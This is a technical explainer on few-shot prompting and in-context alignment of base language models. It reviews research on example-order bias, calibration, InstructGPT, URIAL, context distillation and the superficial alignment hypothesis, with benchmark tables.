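A few-shot prompt with good examples can still fail because of their order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. With one set of four, accuracy ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent depending only on the order of the examples.

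They trace much of this to three biases:

- The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. On a task with 14 categories, adding a first example lowered average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent, because the model often just repeated that example's label.
- It favours labels near the end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative.
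- It favours words that are common in its training data. In the 14-category task, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the categories were equally frequent.

The first two biases resemble the copying that sustains repetition loops. In a test of factual recall with four examples in the prompt, half of the model's answers repeated an answer from those examples, when only about a quarter should have. The stop string prevents a visible loop, but copying can still produce a wrong answer.

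Zhao and colleagues correct for these biases by first running the model on a meaningless input such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave this input a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would have given 50. They then divide each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input and choose the label with the larger result. If the model rates a review 58 per cent positive, the results are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the corrected label is negative. With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 50 to 61.8 per cent. The method increased average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

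In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples after the correction, and that good orders don't transfer between models. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 possible orders for the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

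The full-sized GPT-3's accuracy varied more on some tasks than on others as the examples in the prompt and their order changed. The table shows its average accuracy and standard deviation on each task, alongside the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the whole training set.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 95.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.1 ± 1.7 | 94.7 |
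| Types of question (TREC) | 72.1 ± 2.7 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 97.0 |

Increasing the model's size nearly solved the problem on film reviews, where the smaller 2.7-billion-parameter model had averaged 78.0 with a standard deviation of 10.7, but not on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The figures for the largest model come from only 24 prompts per task because it was expensive to run.

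Lu and colleagues observed that bad example orders usually make the model give nearly every input the same label. They therefore had the model write its own unlabelled test inputs and chose the orders that produced more varied or less overconfident labels. This improved results by a relative 13 per cent without extra labelled data. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that orders which work well everywhere are hard to find.

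### Prompts chosen with hidden data

If the prompt matters this much, someone has to choose it well, which takes labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out that Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of examples and kept those that did best on a validation set. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning, and argue that the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on all the labelled data, including the data used to choose the prompt.

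To see how much the choice of prompt contributes, researchers tested nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on recalling facts such as where Dante was born. Each kind of fact had about twelve candidate prompts. The researchers chose among them using only five labelled examples, checking how well the model predicted each one from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, this method found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a random pick.

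A loss of that size would reverse some of GPT-3's leads over fine-tuned systems but not others. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 11 points higher than the best fine-tuned system that had no access to articles. On WebQuestions, it scored 4 points higher than one such system, the 11-billion-parameter T5.

### What the examples tell the model

A few-shot prompt might teach the model a task, or it might only help the model identify a task it already knows. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. If the model learned the task from how inputs were paired with labels, it should have performed much worse.

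"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. Scores usually stayed well above those without examples. The study tested six models, including the base version of GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Each model made predictions in two ways, by scoring the labels given the input and by scoring the input given each label.

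Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. The examples therefore seem to help by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how inputs and labels are arranged in the prompt.

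This fits the idea that a prompt identifies a familiar kind of document, but random labels are a weak test of it, because a learner that paid close attention to the labels would also be little affected by random ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner starts with odds of a million to one that "positive" has its usual meaning and not the reverse, and expects one label in ten to be wrong. Each correct label multiplies the odds by 9, and each wrong label divides them by 9. Random labels on a two-way task are right about half the time, and after eight right and eight wrong labels the odds are still a million to one.

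Sixteen wrong labels, though, would bring the odds down to about one in two billion. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples, and it kept 97 per cent of the benefit on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J therefore used the pairings far less than the learner in the calculation would.

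Later papers found that this depends on the model. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels in the examples and found that large models followed the reversal, while small ones largely kept to the labels' usual meaning. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognising a task from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels. Recognition improved little with larger models or more examples, whereas learning improved with both.

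The GPT-3 paper had already allowed for both possibilities, noting that translation must be learned in pretraining while artificial tasks might be learned from examples in the prompt. One such task was removing punctuation inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 managed this 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with many. That looks like learning, although the examples may simply have made clear what an odd instruction meant. Examples could not supply an ability that GPT-3 lacked altogether, such as spelling reversed words forwards, where it stayed below 1 per cent even with 100 examples.

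### FLAN and InstructGPT

If examples mostly show the model which known task to do, a little training might remove the need for them. Google tested this with FLAN, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), by tuning a 137-billion-parameter base model on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. It then tested FLAN on types of task left out of the tuning. Without examples, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 by a wide margin on several, including two that test whether one sentence follows from another, a task GPT-3 had been weak at. FLAN started from a different base model, which complicates the comparison, but it also improved greatly on that base model.

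OpenAI's InstructGPT allows a closer comparison because it is GPT-3 with further training. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests with demonstrations of good responses. They then had people rank outputs, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons (± 3). When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix prompting it to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT in 71 per cent (± 4). They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

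OpenAI had chosen the raters, about 40 contractors, partly because they agreed with its researchers. They had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT had been trained to match their particular preferences. A second group, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Any two raters agreed on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, and such disagreement pulls the measured preference towards 50 per cent.

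The requests also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it, so most were plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, which often contained examples or an opening to continue. The result was much the same, which is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage did not come only from how people phrased their requests.

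The prefix is the weakest part of the comparison. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes and submitted their best two. The winner was the one whose outputs got the highest predicted rating, and it was used for every request. A user with one recurring task could write examples of that task, which should work better than a general prefix, so 71 per cent doesn't measure the best that prompting could do.

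Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN data, so that the base model was the same. On customers' requests, raters scored this model about as highly as GPT-3 with the prefix, which somebody had found in an hour, and preferred InstructGPT to it in 78 per cent of direct comparisons. The FLAN examples were the wrong kind for these requests, so fine-tuning on them helped only about as much as the prefix did.

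### Anthropic's assistant prompt

Anthropic studied a much longer prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. At about 4,600 words, it was too long for GPT-3's context window. When a base model continued this document with a new conversation, it tended to write the assistant's part in a similar way, and larger models benefited more.

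Such a prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation. Anthropic therefore trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there, a method it calls context distillation. The training minimises

KL(P(text | prompt) ‖ P_new(text))

where P is the original model and P_new is the model in training, which never sees the prompt. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one.

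Context distillation has features of both prompting and fine-tuning. It changes the weights, but its only description of good behaviour is the same 14 conversations, and its training targets are the base model's own predictions. This means that part of the effect of fine-tuning is to fix in the weights the kind of document the model continues, which a prompt could also set. InstructGPT's 71 per cent result suggests that human demonstrations and rankings add something beyond this, at least compared with a shorter prefix.

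### Short answers and open requests

On tasks with short answers, examples were a good substitute for instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT on standard benchmarks, with and without examples. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Task | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, examples | InstructGPT, no examples | InstructGPT, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
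| Film reviews (SST) | 89.8 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 79.1 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 56.3 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 76.5 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 74.0 | 79.8 | 73.1 | 78.8 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 64.3 | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.9 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 42.6 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 15.2 | 33.3 |
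| French to English | 38.9 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 36.8 |

GPT-3 with examples did better than InstructGPT without them on six of the eight tasks. When both had examples, neither was consistently ahead, and tuning gave a large gain only on the test of whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts without examples still contained an instruction and usually a cue such as "Answer:", and the software cut off each written answer at the first line break, so a base model had little chance to drift off-task.

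TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, some of them chosen because GPT-3 had got them wrong. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for InstructGPT. The examples showed GPT-3 the form of an answer, but didn't stop it from repeating false claims that people often write.

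Only about 18 per cent of customers' requests to OpenAI were for classification and question answering, while about 57 per cent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. InstructGPT handled these open-ended requests much better than GPT-3. Raters found that it more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

Few-shot prompts are also harder to build for such requests. GPT-3's window could hold about fifty corrected sentences of 40 tokens each, but only three stories of 500 tokens with room left for a fourth. A story has several paragraphs, so a line break can't serve as its stop string. And someone who wants one story about a bear at the beach is unlikely to have three others to put in the prompt.

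## Base models prompted as assistants after GPT-3

Later base models have room for the long examples that did not fit in GPT-3's context window. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, accepts 4,096 tokens, twice as many as GPT-3, and Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000. Researchers therefore tried again to make a base model act as an assistant through the prompt alone, an approach they call in-context alignment.

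### Retrieved examples and fixed ones

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) selected examples separately for each request. From 9,716 requests that ChatGPT had answered, a search program picked those most similar to the user's, about nine on average. The base model's prompt contained these requests and their answers, followed by the user's request. GPT-4 then compared the base model's answers to 300 test requests with those of text-davinci-003, an older instruction-tuned model from OpenAI.

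| Model (13 billion parameters) | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, request alone | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 base, about 11 random examples | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 base, about 9 retrieved examples | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 chat, Meta's tuned version | 84.1% |

Random examples produced about three quarters of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from showing the model what kind of document it was in, and the rest came from the examples' relevance. The results were still inconsistent. The base model sometimes refused and sometimes complied when asked to insult the user with swear words, and the examples retrieved for that request included both refusals and ordinary answers.

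In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used one fixed prompt for every request, a method they call URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suits the question, and a closing summary. The answer to the torture question explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

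To test it, they had GPT-4 rate answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. These are the averages over all six ratings:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
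| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18, and retrieved ones raised it to 3.72, so on this test the style of the example answers mattered more than their relevance. But several of the ratings reward the same style that the prompt supplies. People comparing pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4 in 87.8 per cent of cases, which makes the ratings more credible as a measure of what people like, though people may also be swayed by a friendly tone and numbered lists. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

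A token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models had led them to try a prompt. A tuned model wrote an answer with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. With Llama 2 7B, the two models had the same top choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2 per cent. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

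Most of the remaining tokens were words such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals, and they were more common early in an answer. The models mostly agreed on tokens that stated facts. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which other researchers had proposed earlier that year after getting good results from tuning on only 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use when interacting with users.

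### The parts of the prompt and the decoding rule

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, removed parts of the URIAL prompt to see which ones mattered. On the same kind of 5-point test, Llama 2 70B scored 2.12 with the bare request, 2.98 with headings marking the query and the answer, 3.81 with the description of the assistant added, and 4.83 with the examples added as well. Every prompt with examples scored higher than every prompt without them, even when a 7-billion-parameter model had the examples and the 70-billion-parameter model did not.

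When the prompt contained only the description, without headings or examples, the largest model's score fell to 1.74 and its outputs averaged eight words, presumably because nothing showed where an answer should begin.

The decoding rule also contributed to URIAL's success. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL's developers used greedy decoding with a multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.15. On a test of single requests, a later version of the Mistral 7B base model with those settings scored 6.61 out of 10 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse under some other settings, while the tuned version scored about the same under all of them. A suitable decoding rule was therefore enough to get reasonable answers from this base model without examples.

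### The second turn

That test was the first half of MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench to compare more base models, prompted with URIAL, with the versions their developers had tuned. These included GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI let them use through a programme for researchers.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
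|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat tuning only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two of the three models that Lin and colleagues had tested. Stronger base models did not make tuning unnecessary. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the prompted score rose by 0.1 and the tuned score by 1.6. Meta may also have improved its tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better base model, but it gives no sign that the gap was closing.

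The second turn is harder because URIAL's prompt is a list of unrelated questions, each answered once. A new question therefore looks like the next item on the list. But a follow-up such as "Now cut it to two sentences" depends on the previous answer, and the prompt contains no examples of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the examples. Adding single-turn examples lowered the second-turn score, eventually below the base model's score with no examples. Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples in a separately labelled group raised it to 6.71. The tuned version scored 7.73. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the same changes closed a little less than half of the gap with the tuned version.

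Some of the remaining gap may arise because the model's first answer is part of the context for its second, so a poor first answer can make the second worse. Giving the base model the tuned model's first answer would help test this, but the published scores don't isolate this effect.

### More examples, or training on them

Llama 3.1 8B can fit more than 200 examples in its context window, but Zhao and colleagues found that its first-turn score stopped rising at between 10 and 30 good examples and fell slightly beyond 100. Performance on translation and classification often keeps improving with more examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in open-ended tasks the model picks up the style of the answers but gets too weak a signal to learn much else.

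Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding many. Adding the best-scoring of 100 candidates as a fourth example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples brought it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. These scores overstate how well prompting works, because the examples were chosen using the test questions. On a different test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the first added example raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7.3 to 8.6 per cent, and the next two lowered it to 8.2.

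With GPT-3, random labels in the examples did little harm to classification, but on open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13 when each of the six examples had the answer to another example's question. A wrong label is still one of the few words allowed in that place, but an answer about frying a turkey under a question about arithmetic suggests that the document's answers have nothing to do with its questions.

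Removing the questions and keeping only the answers did little harm by comparison. The model scored 6.98, better than the 6.25 it got with no examples.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with instruction tuning on the same examples. On the first turn, the two methods were about equal for Mistral 7B up to 50 examples, and beyond that only tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On the second turn, tuning was clearly better for both models even though the examples had only one turn, possibly because a tuned model doesn't have unrelated example conversations in its context when the follow-up arrives.

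### Tuning without instructions

If answers alone help in a prompt, they might also be enough for training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions removed. They also tuned copies of the model, each on one narrow task, and wrote rules that change the model's probabilities without training. A language model compared each version's answers to ordinary requests with those of Llama 2 7B tuned in the usual way, on instructions and responses. A version as good as the conventionally tuned model would win 50 per cent of the time.

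| Change to Llama 2 7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Tuned on responses without instructions | 43.3% |
| Tuned on school mathematics | 23.7% |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7 per cent for poems, but its table of results has that figure for mathematics.)

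Training on responses alone can't teach a model to match responses to instructions, so the base model must already have much of that ability. A second test supports this conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and checked whether the model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. The base model did so 80.4 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4 per cent.

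A base model can give right answers more probability than wrong ones and still not answer, because text that isn't an answer may be more probable than any answer. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model gives such text 97 per cent of the probability, a tiramisu recipe 2.9 per cent, and answers to other questions 0.1 per cent. If tuning multiplied the weight of every answer by 100 and changed nothing else, the three shares would become 24, 73 and 3 per cent. Raising the probability of answers in general can therefore be enough to make the model usually write the right recipe, even if none of the tuning examples involved tiramisu.

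The results for the narrow tasks are more surprising, because training on poems demonstrates the wrong response to most requests. The model tuned on poetry still usually answered other requests in prose. The model tuned on mathematics answered a question about the names of US states normally, but tended to end its general answers with four hash signs and a whole number, as its training examples did. Only the model tuned on chess kept to its task, writing almost nothing but chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

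The three rules work by multiplying the base model's distribution by a second one:

P(w | x) = P_base(w | x) × P_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z(x) rescales the result to sum to one. The rules give each token a score, which has the same effect as adding that score to its logit:

1. The score of the end-of-text token rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. Halfway through, this multiplies the odds of stopping by about 1,800.
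2. Fifteen tokens have a fixed change in score throughout. For example, the rule lowers the probability of the bracket that begins the template's markers, and of "I" and "should", which the base model often used to refuse or hedge.
3. Every token that the response has already used loses 1.5 points, which amounts to a presence penalty of 1.5.

Removing the first rule lowered the win rate from 24.4 to 10.4 per cent. Removing the second lowered it to 16.3 per cent, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3 per cent. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt explains that the third rule was needed because base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it.

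The rules make the model stop, keep it from copying the template, and discourage repetition. They contain no information about any subject or about what the user wants. They are still enough to produce a reasonable answer in many cases, which is strong evidence that the ability to answer is largely present in the base model. However, the prompt also had markers showing where the response should begin, and Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules on a separate set of requests. The resulting model still lost three quarters of its comparisons with a model tuned on only about 1,000 examples.

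Instruction data in pretraining could explain some of this, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the training experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included such data. Tuning on responses alone raised the model's win rate from 4.7 to 43.7 per cent.

### Does changing few tokens make tuning superficial?

Lin and colleagues inferred that tuning is superficial because it changed few tokens, but the number was small partly because of how they measured it. At every position, they had the base model continue the tuned model's text, so a disagreement at one token never affected the text that followed. If the models agreed at 77.7 per cent of positions, independently at each one, a base model generating its own text would match the tuned model's first 20 tokens only 0.6 per cent of the time. An opening such as "Thank you for asking!" also makes a polite answer a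 likely continuation for a base model, so later agreement is to be expected.

Stylistic tokens can also affect whether the content is right. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a base model wrote the text, but a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the probability of the base model's top token fell below a threshold of 30 or 40 per cent. In one problem, 43 students tried out for a basketball team and 26 got called back. Llama 2 70B immediately answered that 21 didn't make it. When the tuned model supplied the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

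On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the base version of Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7 per cent of problems, and the small tuned model solved 4.7 per cent. Together they solved 86 per cent, slightly more than the tuned 27-billion-parameter version. In most of the tests, the small model supplied only about a tenth of the tokens. The base model evidently had the ability already, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that abilities come from pretraining. But such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with its other claim, that tuning mainly teaches style.

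Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested the importance of changed tokens more directly in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version had almost the same next-token distribution as the base model at more than 98 per cent of positions. The team then generated text with one model, taking tokens from the other only where the two distributions clearly differed.

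| Model that writes | Tokens changed by the other model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.9% (about 38 per answer) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 5% (about 29 per answer) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |

The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Replacing fewer than 40 tokens per answer was enough to produce or remove the whole benefit of the training. Replacing only the first few had a measurable effect, because the rest of the answer continued from the changed text. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader, who couldn't have told from the tokens alone that they would spoil the solution.

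Supervised tuning on worked solutions changed more positions than reinforcement learning did. The share of positions that change therefore depends on the training method and isn't a reliable measure of how much a model has learned.

Hewitt and colleagues make a related point about chess. A weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but knowing which moves to change, and how, may take all the strong program's skill. Their three rules show that part of the difference between base and tuned models is simple to describe, but the rule-based model still lost some comparisons, so the rest of the difference may not be.

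*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also tests the hypothesis, defining superficial knowledge as what a model can gain when only its final layer, which turns internal states into token scores, changes. This knowledge was enough to make outputs safe and non-toxic, but the model still fell short of the fully tuned version on mathematics and TruthfulQA.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to restrict the term to the final layer. They instead measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. Let θ be the pretrained model, T a task and δ the required score. The complexity of the task is then the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

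C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or additional weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No method can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

Their results mostly support the hypothesis in this form. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2 per cent, while none of the unadapted models they tested scored above 29.6 per cent. But the program length needed depends on the target score. To reach its best result on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as length limits, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed about 3 megabytes. After the developers' own tuning,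 programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference.

This definition makes the dispute easier to settle, but it also changes the claim. A short program need not be about style, and it can be hard to find, just as a safe's combination is only a few bytes long but hard to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the work of finding it, which is much of what tuning does.

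### Where base models are better, and where the gap remains

Tuning makes models worse at some tasks. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often, while the base model's choices were much closer to even.

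The 70-billion-parameter models also played a game in which they chose one of several places to hide, and an opponent who could see their probabilities searched the most likely one. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Perfectly random hiding would score 71, the base model scored 51, and the best tuned model scored 6. This fits the lower entropy of tuned models, which makes their next choice easier to guess.

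In each of four small poetry contests, readers judged a poem by the base model the most original. They never judged one of its poems the most pleasant, and preferred one overall only once. Its poems also had the lowest median rank for preference. West and Potts kept sampling until they had enough poems with the required four lines, so the results reflect the quality of the base model's usable poems, but not how often it failed to produce one.

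Switching between a base model and a tuned model within a text can preserve some variety. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that this gives more varied output than switching between two tuned models. In longer stories, it also gave more varied plots than the tuned model alone, at similar quality.

Prompted base models can also recall facts better than chat models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 2 70B scored 34.3 on Natural Questions with URIAL's prompt, while Meta's chat version scored 29.4. The prompted base model was also better at using software tools, but worse at longer dialogues and at following explicit instructions.

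On most specialised tasks, the tuned versions remain ahead. Fei and colleagues averaged scores on eleven tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, with greedy decoding throughout:

| Model | Base, request alone | Base, URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 47.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.4 | 59.8 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 28.9 | 16.2 | 39.2 |

URIAL made OLMo worse because the model began refusing harmless questions as unsafe. A prompt that works for one base model can fail on another, just as good orderings of the examples in a prompt did with GPT-3.

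The gap remains in newer models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that URIAL and ordinary few-shot prompts gave modest improvements in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, and that larger improvements required more training data or added weights. With the best adaptation they found, the pretrained version of SmolLM3 reached 58.4 per cent on school mathematics and 49.6 per cent on IFEval, compared with 82.8 and 70.5 per cent for the tuned version. The tuned version had an advantage because its training included practice data for both tests.

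These models have 3 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot check whether a prompt would work better with the base versions of the leading models, because those versions have not been released.
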